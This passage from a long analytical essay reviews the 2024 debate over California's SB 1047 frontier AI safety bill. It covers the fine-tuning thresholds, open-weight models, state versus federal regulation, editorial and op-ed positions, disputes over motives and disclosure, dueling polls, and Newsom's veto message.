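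None of the three replies deals with this. Lessig gives the best partial answer, that developers already owed reasonable care under negligence law and published their models anyway. But a statute with penalties and an attorney general to enforce it is more frightening than a duty that no court has yet applied to open weights. The strong form therefore still stands as a prediction that the bill would have made open releases of the very largest models somewhat rarer, though neither side estimated by how much.

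### What the fine-tuning threshold changed

The legislature tried to ease the problem by letting responsibility pass to someone who changed a model heavily. The June 5 version of the bill set the threshold at 25 percent of the computing power used in the original training. The committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the earlier threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^26, about eight times higher. For very large models, the committee's version therefore shifted responsibility away from the original developer after less additional computing.

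The August amendments then added the $10 million minimum. Calvin presented it as a protection for open source, and it did protect people who fine-tune models. He also said the bill would count only the fine-tuning a person did themselves, because someone who downloads an open model may not know how much others have already fine-tuned it.

thezvi read SB 1047's final rule to mean that the original developer stayed responsible for any copy of its model that someone fine-tuned for under $10 million. The legislature presumably intended this, despite the gap in the bill's definitions. Removing safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so on that reading the developer was still responsible for the copies most likely to worry it.

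The $10 million minimum could even have made things worse for the original developer over time. At first it would have made no difference, because if 2 × 10^26 operations cost $150 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $22.5 million, which is more than the minimum. But if computing power became ten times cheaper, $10 million would buy about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Someone else could then put more computation into a model than some developers had used to train theirs, and on thezvi's reading the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

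A different August amendment helped the original developer more. The final text covered only harm that a model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model but could just as easily have built a dangerous one from scratch. The original developer would not be liable because its model made no difference. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to ask whether the harm would have happened but for the developer's actions. That test would protect a company whose open model is no better than what criminals already have, but it would give much less protection to a company that publishes the most capable open model.

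The legislature also softened the ban on release. The summer version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model or a copy of it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final version changed this to "will cause or materially enable". The change matters for open weights because ruling out everything a model can do when strangers use it is much harder than judging what is likely to happen.

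### Open-weight models in 2026

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can observe whether it would have discouraged open releases. American companies had other reasons for caution. In July 2025, ten months after the veto, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that his company would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) described a November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairmen found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. They considered this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

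Li had called open-source development important to the private sector, and these companies' choices support her. But Li, Bengio, Marcus and Lessig did not mention foreign developers in their pieces. Even if SB 1047 had covered a Chinese model, California could not have recalled its weights. If the bill had made American companies more reluctant to publish model weights, it might have increased the dependence the chairmen complained about.

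Further evidence supports Bengio's worry about releases that nobody can undo. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to models. Keeping a model closed evidently doesn't keep every criminal from using it. The agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is therefore evidence of misuse, but not of the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

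The House chairmen wanted the United States to build up its own open models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They did not conclude that open release was a mistake. The ban they wanted would regulate where people use a model, much as Ng had proposed, but would do little to stop an attacker who has already downloaded one.

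## Should California have acted before Congress?

The House chairmen who objected to Chinese models in 2026 wanted federal rules. SB 1047 was a state bill about a technology that companies sell across the country, so someone could agree with everything in it and still think Congress should have acted instead. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, listed the proper role of state governments, along with innovation and safety, among the questions the bill had raised. Editorial boards also had to decide whether a law with known faults was better than no law.

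### Where four editorial boards stood

The Los Angeles Times editorial board supported the bill, while The Economist opposed it. The blogger thezvi wrote in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* that these were the only major media positions he had seen by late August 2024. After the veto, the Financial Times editorial board called for clearer rules. In his American Spectator column *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, Greenhut also cited an editorial from the Southern California News Group, which publishes the Orange County Register and other newspapers. The table is not a full count of editorial positions.

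| Editorial board | Date | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | August 22, 2024 | Pass the bill | Congress has stalled, and a state law could push it to act |
| The Economist | Second half of August 2024 | Veto the bill | Lawmakers should deal with harms that AI already causes |
| Financial Times | Soon after the veto | Rework the rules | Regulation is worth getting right, preferably at the federal level |
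| Southern California News Group | Around the time of the veto | Apparently against the bill | Laws should address actual problems, by Greenhut's account |

The Economist's board argued in *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good* that future risks are hard to legislate against because they are hard to quantify. It thought the bill rested mostly on a "quasi-religious belief" in catastrophe, though it granted that protecting whistleblowers made sense and that lawmakers might eventually need specific safety rules. It did not discuss whether California or Congress should act.

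thezvi complained that the board gave no argument for this. It did give one, which was that making nuclear or biological weapons requires tightly controlled tools and materials. But a cyberattack on a power grid needs no such materials, and the board had just listed cyberattacks among the harms the bill covered.

### The case for going first

The Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* appeared on the day of the bill's last amendment. The board's argument goes roughly like this:

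1. Ideally Congress would set the rules, because otherwise companies face a patchwork of state laws.
2. Congress has been unable or unwilling to regulate big tech. Bills on data privacy and children's safety online have stalled for years, and House Republicans have said they will not support new AI regulation.
3. California has gone first before, on net neutrality, data privacy and children's safety online.
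4. A California law can press the federal government to set standards that replace it, and can serve as a backstop until then.
5. So the legislature should pass SB 1047.

The board described the bill fairly, including the "reasonable care" standard added that month, although it made the CalCompute cluster sound more certain than it was. thezvi agreed with the verdict but doubted that the board had thought much about how the bill would work in detail. The first four premises would support almost any California bill on AI safety, good or bad. To argue for this particular bill, the board relied mainly on its expert backers and on the general point that lawmakers who wait too long end up playing catch-up, as they had with social media.

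Hardly anyone in 2024 disputed that Congress was unlikely to act soon. KQED's *California Blinks* described SB 1047 as one of hundreds of state bills proposed while Congress did nothing meaningful about catastrophic risks. The blogger thezvi called the preference for a federal law one of the best criticisms of the bill, but supported the bill anyway because he did not expect Congress to act soon, whoever won the presidency. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, gave the same reply in his post *In Support of SB 1047*.

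Premises 2 and 3 together undermine half of premise 4. California passed its privacy law in 2018, and more than a dozen states had followed by 2024, but Congress had not, as the board itself complained. The children's safety law did not work well even as a backstop, because a federal judge blocked it in 2023 after NetChoice sued. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Senator Wiener also cited privacy and net neutrality when he called the veto a missed opportunity for California to lead again. Both are decent precedents for California protecting people while Congress fails to act, but poor ones for California getting Congress to act.

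Still, the pressure could work. Companies that fight federal rules while they face no rules at all may start asking for them once California has its own, since one national law is easier to follow than several. By 2025 it was easy to find complaints that could lead companies to do this. The R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* warned that all American tech companies would in practice be subject to California's laws unless federal law preempted (overrode) them. But a company could want Congress to override California's rules without wanting federal rules that are as strict.

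California enacted SB 53, the milder successor to SB 1047, in September 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to work out a national approach to AI and to challenge conflicting state laws. The same month, New York's governor signed a law on frontier models, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's.

### A patchwork or a California standard?

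Critics of state action complained that companies would face a patchwork of state laws, and also that California would end up making the law for everyone. For frontier models, the second outcome was much more likely.

A patchwork of state laws is a real nuisance when states regulate how people use AI. Thirty-one states had passed some kind of AI law by August 2024, according to a Cato Institute count in the Columbia Journalism Review, on matters such as deepfakes and facial recognition. A company can label political ads differently in Texas and Ohio, but it can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so it would probably follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) accordingly described SB 1047 as a de facto national standard. A developer could have run any extra tests another state demanded, and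 would have been stuck only if one state had forbidden what another required.

Greenhut makes his best argument when he asks whether "the nation's most progressive Legislature" should create a standard for everyone. A Texan can't vote against a California legislator, so she would have no say in rules that shape the products she uses.

Congress can override California's law, but a Congress too divided to pass an AI law may also be too divided to cancel California's. Supporters could still cite that power, though the answer is weaker if the Los Angeles Times is right about Congress. A better answer is that Texans would also have no say if California did nothing, because a company in San Francisco would then decide how carefully to test a model that could help someone attack the Texas power grid.

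In its letter opposing the bill, which thezvi quoted, OpenAI wrote that AI's implications for competitiveness and national security required federal regulation. The argument has some merit, because federal agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons that would help anyone judge whether a model is dangerous. But under SB 1047, developers would have run the tests rather than California officials, and they could have consulted federal agencies.

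thezvi proposed a way to find out how much the objection mattered. Would OpenAI support an identical bill if it were a federal law and federal agencies enforced it? He couldn't find a single provision in the four-page letter that OpenAI objected to, apart from the fact that a state was making the rules. He also noted that OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content that would have reached outside the state just as SB 1047 would. OpenAI explained that states had a role to play on such issues. It could consistently hold that labels are a state matter and bioweapons are not. In that case, though, its objection is to states dealing with weapons, and not to one state setting rules for the whole country.

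### The Financial Times and its critics

The Financial Times preferred federal safety rules and thought that lawmakers should "rework and clarify vague rules". Two groups replied in October 2024, one because the paper wanted to change the bill and the other because it thought changes could help.

In its *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that had supported SB 1047, accepted that federal rules would be better but wrote that states could not wait while Congress was "bogged down in election-year politicking". This was a weak reason, since the election was three weeks away. The Los Angeles Times gave a stronger one when it pointed to the years of failed bills. The center also saw no need to rework the rules and wanted state or federal lawmakers to pass them swiftly. It pointed out that the legislature had already amended the bill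 several times to meet objections, but it did not defend the wording that critics still found vague, such as "unreasonable risk".

Hodan Omaar (2024) replied in *California Legislators Are Not Equipped to Rework Their AI Law*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She agreed with the board that getting regulation right was worth the effort, but argued that no redrafting would fix the bill because legislators did not know enough about how AI harms arise and develop in the real world.

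If she is right, Congress has the same problem, so her argument supports waiting, not federal rules. It is also stronger against some parts of the bill than others. Legislators who don't know how harms will develop have good reason not to write detailed technical standards into law, but they also have a reason to require incident reports.

The Financial Times is sensible to prefer federal rules, but that preference doesn't help California decide what to do while there are none. Omaar read the board as telling California's legislators to redraft their bill, and they did roughly that the following year.

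### Sign now and fix it later?

Assemblymember Jim Wood admitted that he knew very little about AI, but defended the bill by saying he liked the way he might be "doing this wrong" better than nobody doing anything. Greenhut, who quoted him, replied that a mistake by California would derail a technology with many potential benefits.

Herbert Lin, in *California’s AI safety bill is under fire*, made a much better case. The Los Angeles Times published his op-ed on September 19, when the final text was on Newsom's desk and the governor could only sign it or veto it. Lin argued:

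1. A veto would signal that no regulation of AI is acceptable, probably until a catastrophe happens.
2. Most AI companies opposed the bill on principle. Anthropic was the exception, because it asked for specific changes and got many of them.
3. After a veto, the companies would have little reason to work on another bill, because having no significant regulation suits them.
4. If the bill became law, they would have a strong reason to help correct its defects.
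5. So Newsom should sign it and invite its opponents to propose corrections.

Lin conceded that the companies' objections were not frivolous and that the bill very likely needed further amendment. His argument therefore requires only that the bill could be fixed.

Anthropic's experience supports him. The company told Newsom in August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. thezvi's estimate was higher, that Anthropic had got at least 75 percent of what it asked for, weighted by importance. Anthropic still disliked some of the audit rules, the treatment of injunctions and the customer checks for cloud companies, the sort of defects Lin hoped to correct after signing. OpenAI's letter fits his description of the other companies. But some opponents, such as the California Chamber of Commerce,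 did engage with the text. The Chamber's complaint about a catch-22 led to an amendment.

The main objection to Lin is that laws are hard to undo. The day after the veto, Dean Ball wrote in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the bill would have created a new auditing industry and a regulator to oversee it, and that liability was the only major provision that had received much public debate. Auditors whose income depends on a law will lobby to keep it, and these auditors would have been defending rules that few people had examined. Greenhut's complaint about "another bureaucracy" was less accurate by then, because the legislature had dropped the Frontier Model Division.

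In premise 4, Lin also considers only one side's incentives. If the bill had become law, its supporters would have had what they wanted and less reason to bargain. Opponents only had to persuade the governor to block the bill, but amending it later would have required majorities in two houses that had just passed it by wide margins. Newsom could have invited corrections, but he couldn't have made the legislature pass them.

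In Lin's favour, the legislature could have changed the audit rules during its 2025 session, before the first audits were due.

Other laws give Lin mixed support. California's legislature passed its privacy law in a hurry in June 2018, then amended it that September and again in 2019, before it took effect in 2020. These are the kind of revisions Lin had in mind. But in November 2020 the state's voters made the law stricter, created an agency to enforce it, and limited the legislature's power to weaken it, so someone worried about laws that only grow could cite the same example.

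Colorado comes even closer to Lin's plan. In May 2024 its governor signed a law on the use of AI in decisions about things like loans, insurance and education, while telling legislators that he had reservations and wanted them to improve it. The law got the two sides to negotiate, as Lin would have predicted, but they failed to agree on changes in the regular 2025 session. That August, still without an agreement, legislators postponed the law's start to June 2026.

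### Lin's forecast after the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill ten days after Lin's op-ed appeared, although he accepted that California might well be justified in acting alone while Congress did not. Two weeks later, in the American Enterprise Institute article *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, Bailey (2024) made the opposite forecast to Lin's. He thought the veto could lead to more pragmatic safety policies if people based them on research and worked towards consensus.

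Bailey was more accurate about the process. The veto did not mean that Newsom would reject all regulation until a catastrophe happened. His working group, which Fei-Fei Li helped lead, was meant to help the state develop "workable guardrails", according to the California State Senate website, and he signed SB 53 a year after the veto.

Lin's view of the companies held up better. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. Anthropic was also the company Lin had singled out for negotiating over SB 1047, so its endorsement is little evidence that the veto made the other companies more cooperative.

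The new law, SB 53, was also much easier for the companies to accept. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report some incidents, but it has no shutdown requirement and no yearly outside audits. The weaker law is consistent with both Lin's expectation that a veto would strengthen the companies' position and Bailey's hope for something more pragmatic. Which of them was right about the substance depends on whether the provisions California gave up would have made models safer. The veto also delayed regulation, since SB 1047's first duties would have begun in 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect.

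## Arguments about motives, money and disclosure

Herbert Lin predicted that AI companies would have little reason to negotiate after a veto, because having no significant regulation suited them. That was a guess about motive, and a fairly polite one. Other writers accused the bill's opponents of lying for profit, or called its supporters extremists. Such attacks tend to mix up three things:

- **An undisclosed interest:** the writer stands to gain from the outcome, and readers don't know it.
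- **An accusation of bad faith:** the writer supposedly doesn't believe the argument, or is hiding its real purpose.
- **Evidence that a claim is false:** for claims about what SB 1047 required, this usually means the bill's text.

An interest or a hidden purpose doesn't make a claim false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50 percent likely to be true, hears an expert make it, and moves up to 80 percent. The reader then learns that the expert would have made the claim whether or not it was true. The expert's statement is therefore no evidence either way, so the reader should go back to 50 percent, not to zero.

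Someone's interests matter most when readers can't check their claims. Readers could look up whether the bill required a kill switch in downloaded models, but not whether startups would leave California, so it made sense to ask who was predicting it. Interests are also decent evidence of what someone will do. Bengio, for example, argued in his op-ed that nobody can count on companies to put safety first when the incentives to pursue profit are so immense.

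### Lovely's case against the industry

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, gave the fullest version of the supporters' argument. He wrote in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047* that he had spent nearly three months reporting on the bill full time. The Nation published his first article, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), on August 15, 2024. In it, he argued that AI companies had asked for regulation and then fought it when a legislature proposed some. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us", yet no major AI company supported the bill. Google and Meta opposed it openly. OpenAI and Anthropic had been more cautious, but they belonged to TechNet, a trade group that was fighting it.

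This is a good reason to discount the companies' earlier speeches, but a weaker reason to dismiss their objections. A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. Lovely expected this reply and mocked it, but we can test it by asking what rules a company would accept, which Anthropic had explained in detail. Lovely pointed out that Anthropic had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, and that such investments can affect a company's priorities. But Anthropic had the same investors later that month, when it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

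Lovely was harsher about the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, writing that its founders and partners had "brazenly lied" about the bill. They had claimed that developers would have to certify that their models could not be used to cause harm. Lovely cited the bill's definition of "reasonable assurance", which is good evidence that the claim was false. To show that they lied, he would also have needed evidence that they knew it was false. The firm had written to Wiener about the bill, so it had presumably read the text, but people sometimes misread bills they dislike.

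The day after the veto, Lovely wrote in Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that the industry mainly didn't want to be liable for harm. In his view, insiders couldn't say so and made other arguments instead. He may well have been right about many of them. But if we assume that every argument a company makes hides one it can't make, no argument can count in its favour. Lovely's more useful point, which readers can check, was that opponents often attacked versions of the bill that didn't exist.

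In a Guardian op-ed in October, Lovely extended the charge to Congress, which he thought was putting off AI regulation to avoid upsetting one of the country's wealthiest industries. He quoted Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, on a "moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street". Lovely's own reporting doesn't quite fit this division, since he had written in September about dozens of AI workers who signed a letter supporting the bill against their bosses' wishes.

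### Ball and Chau on the people behind the bill

Opponents made a similar argument about the bill's supporters, focusing on their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund sponsored the bill, got money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement. Fortune reported that when someone posted a list of affiliated groups that supported SB 1047, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things", without making any claim about the bill.

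Dean Ball gave a much more detailed account in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, published by the news site Pirate Wires in August. He asked why a politician who wanted to represent San Francisco in Congress would alienate the technology industry. He answered that Wiener had known effective altruists for years through his work on housing, a cause Open Philanthropy had supported with about $5 million. Ball wrote that Congress had heard from more than 150 people at a series of forums on AI, while Wiener relied on a small group with one view. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and "drafted the bill in all but name".

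The last claim is roughly true, and Lovely also reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, helped craft the bill. But this is less damning than it sounds, because sponsors normally help write bills. Ball was less accurate when he wrote that almost everyone relevant outside the movement opposed the bill, since Lawrence Lessig and Notion supported it. Another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, is also hard to fit into this account. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill and cheerfully wrote of "our conspiracy", described the group as an ordinary progressive nonprofit that had contributed the idea for CalCompute.

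Ball's best point was that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. While helping with the bill, Hendrycks co-founded a startup that might have sold services to companies that had to comply with it. After Pirate Wires reported this, he announced that he would divest. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after such criticism. Ball also suggested that people who draft a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. These are fair reasons to look closely at the audit rules, which would have created a market for such services, but they don't show that the rules were bad.

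Brian Chau attacked a spring version of the bill in his newsletter From the New World. He called the Center for AI Safety "an extremist organization" that thought AI research was likely to lead to extinction, and named Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, among the movement's donors. He concluded that the bill was therefore "designed to harm AI research itself". That conclusion doesn't follow from the sponsors' beliefs, because people who fear extinction could sponsor anything from a mild testing rule to a ban on large models. Determining which they had sponsored requires reading the bill.

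He did read parts of the bill. He objected that it covered models with "similar or greater performance" to those above the compute threshold, so an efficient startup could fall under it. This criticism was sound for the version he had, but not for later versions. He also claimed that failed predictions could lead to prison, which Brookings refuted without relying on who had paid for the claim.

### Who would have captured the regulator?

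Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry or another interest group gains so much influence over the rules that they serve that group instead of the public. Large companies can benefit even from rules that cost them money. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while a rival with $10 million spends half.

Chau predicted that the bill would "permanently entrench" large AI companies. Astral Codex Ten replied that opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta proved such critics "exactly wrong". The companies' opposition is good evidence that they didn't expect the bill to help them. The bill's $100 million threshold explains why, since it would have exempted their small rivals. But companies can misjudge their interests, so their opposition doesn't prove that the bill wouldn't have entrenched them.

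Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, Democrats from Silicon Valley, noted in an August 19 letter to the speaker of the California Assembly that supporters often defended the bill by pointing out that it covered only a few major firms (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They argued that those firms would then be the ones with a reason to influence the regulator, and could do so even if they had fought the law at first. But this would be true of any rule that exempts small companies, and the usual alternative is to burden them as well.

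Chau also used "captured" in another sense, warning that California would fall to an "extreme ideology". Lovely thought the industry had won over politicians before a regulator existed for it to capture.

He also pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed to speak for "little tech", had invested in OpenAI and Facebook. Those investments undermine the firm's image, but it's hard to say what they imply about the bill. If SB 1047 had entrenched the biggest companies, the firm would have gained on those investments and lost on its startups. You can't infer which side an investor should take from its holdings without knowing what the bill would do.

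### What Fortune told its readers

The best-known complaint about disclosure concerned Fei-Fei Li's op-ed in Fortune. Lovely objected that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed Li's billion-dollar AI startup and that Fortune's readers weren't told. He was right about the omission, since Li mentioned neither the startup nor the investor, and Fortune introduced her only as a computer scientist widely known as the "Godmother of AI". Fortune's news report on the veto in September did mention the company, World Labs, which had raised $230 million.

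Nine days after Li's op-ed, Fortune published Bengio's reply, with a note at the end that Wiener's office had facilitated it. The note gave no details, so the office might have only passed the article to an editor, or it might have suggested the subject. The timing suited Wiener, whose August amendments went through committee the same day.

Bengio had help from a politician who wanted the bill to pass, which helps explain how the article came to appear. Li's financial link to a firm that wanted the bill to fail gave her a possible reason to oppose it. Her link needed disclosing at least as much as his, and a single sentence would have been enough.

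The bill probably didn't matter much to her directly. World Labs had raised $230 million and could hardly have spent $100 million of it on one training run, so it was unlikely to face the bill's main duties soon. More plausibly, the link made her more receptive to her investor's arguments, or the firm backed her partly because they already agreed. Lovely wrote that she was "parroting" the firm's talking points. She and the firm did both use the phrase "little tech", but people on the same side of a campaign pick up each other's phrases. Bengio likewise called the bill "light touch", which was Wiener's favourite description of it.

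Li's startup and ties to investors don't affect whether her arguments were right. She misread the shutdown rule, but her complaint that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes was true. In *Dear Fei-Fei,* Marcus answered her claims one by one without relying on her finances.

### From an op-ed to Congress

Li's op-ed had more influence than most because campaigners and politicians quickly took it up. The California Chamber of Commerce summarised it the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. The Chamber repeated her warnings about the kill switch and the "death knell" for academic AI, but left out her complaint about bias and deepfakes, her statement that legislation was critical, and her offer to work with Wiener on a better bill.

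Two days later CalChamber (2024) combined her op-ed with a statement by academic researchers and an August 7 letter from Lofgren to Wiener. The Chamber was now presenting a famous scientist, university researchers and a leading Democrat alongside its own coalition of business groups.

On August 15, Lofgren, Eshoo and six other Democrats from California's congressional delegation (Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this intervention in state legislation "admittedly unusual". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, followed on August 16, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

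Both the letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li's op-ed, as Lovely noted, and neither mentioned her startup. Pelosi called Li "California's top AI academic and researcher" and described her warning in nearly the same words as the opening sentence of the Chamber's summary, which suggests that Pelosi's staff had seen the summary. A coalition of groups then quoted the eight members in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024).

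A scientist, a business lobby, nine members of Congress and a coalition all criticized the bill, but on the kill switch, at least, much of their agreement went back to one op-ed. Repeating the op-ed's claims added no evidence for them, though a governor reading all this might have thought that each critic had found fault with the bill independently.

According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the eight members also worried that developers could not certify outcomes without violating users' privacy. This is a real problem for a company that has to watch for misuse, although the bill didn't require developers to monitor copies on other people's computers. Lofgren and Eshoo had their committee's staff study the August amendments. They welcomed several of the changes but still opposed the bill.

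In their August 19 letter, they argued that restricting open models in California would achieve little, because someone could release the same model in another state and Californians could download it. But the bill applied to developers regardless of where they were based. They also wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make weapons. The Economist made a similar argument, and neither argument covers cyberattacks.

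### Donations, shares and a seat in Congress

Lovely also looked for financial explanations of the politicians' opposition. In The American Prospect, he added up donations from the top 20 career contributors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Leading AI companies and investors had given the three over $2.7 million, and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million. Together, these made up nearly half the total. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team.

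These figures sound worse than they are because they cover whole careers, include donations from the companies' employees, and are a share of the top contributors' money rather than of everything the three representatives had raised. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many of those employees live and vote, so they would have had reason to listen to those employees even without the donations.

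People offered at least three unflattering explanations for Pelosi's statement. According to Lovely, her household owned between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock and options. Astral Codex Ten mentioned her donors. Brice, citing Politico, noted that Wiener wanted her House seat and might have had to run against her daughter Christine for it. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Any of these motives would explain the statement, but a simpler explanation is that she trusted Lofgren and Li. Her motives are also poor evidence of whether the bill was ill informed.

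Lovely's article in the Prospect now carries a correction because an earlier version wrongly suggested that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz had early access to a Chamber of Commerce poll. The article's criticism of the poll's questions needed no correction, and readers could check it against the questions themselves.

### How to get 28 percent or 62 percent

The Chamber's poll found that only 28 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047, while 46 percent opposed it. Polls taken around the same time by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for regulation, found majorities in favour. Each poll sampled about a thousand Californians and had a sampling error of only a few percentage points, so most of the gap came from differences in the questions.

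Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, published the Chamber's wording. Before asking about the bill, the pollsters told people that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. (The state had about 18 million jobs in total.) They then described SB 1047 as a law that would:

1. create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed";
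2. require small startups to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out orders from "state bureaucrats";
3. lead companies to leave California, according to "some".

The question included no argument for the bill and no mention of safety. The bill did include a new agency at the time, but few small startups could have spent enough on training to risk the fine described in the question. A Chamber spokesperson told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener told him that it "describes a made-up bill no one is authoring".

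In July, AIPI (2024) described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then told respondents that supporters worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents worried about red tape, companies leaving, and small and open-source developers. Respondents favoured the bill by 59 percent to 20 percent. The question was much fairer, but it wasn't neutral. It said that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound ill-tempered, and it omitted objections about vague wording and the case for federal rules.

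Support was also weaker than the poll's headline figure. Only 47 percent of respondents wanted their state representatives to vote for the bill, and 38 percent weren't sure. The proposed Frontier Model Division had 53 percent support.

An AIPI poll in early August found 65 percent in favour of the bill, and Lovely reported 70 percent support in another AIPI poll later that month. In the early August poll, 70 percent was instead the share who agreed most with the supporters' arguments. *California Likely Voter Survey* reports 77 percent support in the sponsors' own poll in May.

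Ball responded to these numbers by helping AIPI write a new poll, which was more useful than dismissing them on the grounds that AIPI exists to promote regulation. Respondents heard that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certification, create a state board and let the attorney general sue. They also heard that it might harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported the results from mid-September.

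| Poll | Who chose the wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | AIPI | 59% | 20% |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | Pollster for the Chamber | 28% | 46% |
| September 13–14 | AIPI and Ball | 62% | 25% |

When an opponent of the bill helped word the poll, support stayed within the range AIPI had found on its own. AIPI had an interest in the result, but that seems to have distorted the main number very little.

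The margin narrowed as respondents heard more. After hearing a fuller set of arguments, 54 percent agreed more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents. When the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48 to 33. Most people had probably never thought about the bill before, so their answers depended heavily on what they had just heard.

The poll results also seemed to conflict on who should regulate AI. In the Chamber's poll, 51 percent thought the federal government was best placed to make AI safety policy, and 25 percent preferred the state. In AIPI and Ball's joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. A voter could consistently favor the federal government in the first poll and California in the second, because only the second poll included a question about what to do if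 Congress did not act.

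## Newsom's veto message and the columns that judged it

AIPI and Ball polled voters in mid-September 2024, when Newsom had two weeks to decide on SB 1047. On September 17, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he warned that the bill could have a "chilling effect". He also distinguished AI's demonstrable risks from its hypothetical ones, and said he couldn't solve for everything. *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, by thezvi, reports that the odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent that day on the betting site Polymarket.

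In his veto message of September 29, Newsom argued that a model's size is a poor measure of danger, that a law on large models would give the public a false sense of security, that rules should depend on where people use AI, and that regulation must rest on evidence. He left out most of what the op-eds had fought over, including open-source models, the shutdown rule, perjury and developers' liability.

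Newsom (2024) also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. These concessions meant he could not rely on several of the arguments other opponents had made, including the R Street coalition's complaint that the harms were theoretical. As thezvi pointed out, SB 1047 mainly required companies that spend over $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. Newsom therefore needed to show that something was wrong with this particular bill.

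### Echoes of the op-eds

Some of his points resemble ones that other writers had already published.

| Newsom's point | Earlier writer with a similar point | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Size is a poor measure of danger | Weil, who noted that an expensive model isn't necessarily dangerous | Weil wanted developers to face more liability |
| Rules should depend on where people use AI | Ng, who wanted to regulate applications | Ng stressed that developers can't control how people use a model; Newsom stressed how risky the setting is |
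| Regulation must rest on evidence | Ball, who wanted policy to respond to known facts | Ball doubted that dangerous models were close; Newsom wanted safety protocols anyway |

None of this shows that Newsom got his arguments from these writers. The idea of regulating AI by its use was already common, and the European Union's AI Act, which became law that summer, classifies many systems by use. The evidence of influence is strongest for Li, because on the day of the veto Newsom named her as one of three experts who would help the state develop guardrails. But his message does not include her best-known warnings, about the kill switch and academic AI.

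### Is size a poor measure of danger?

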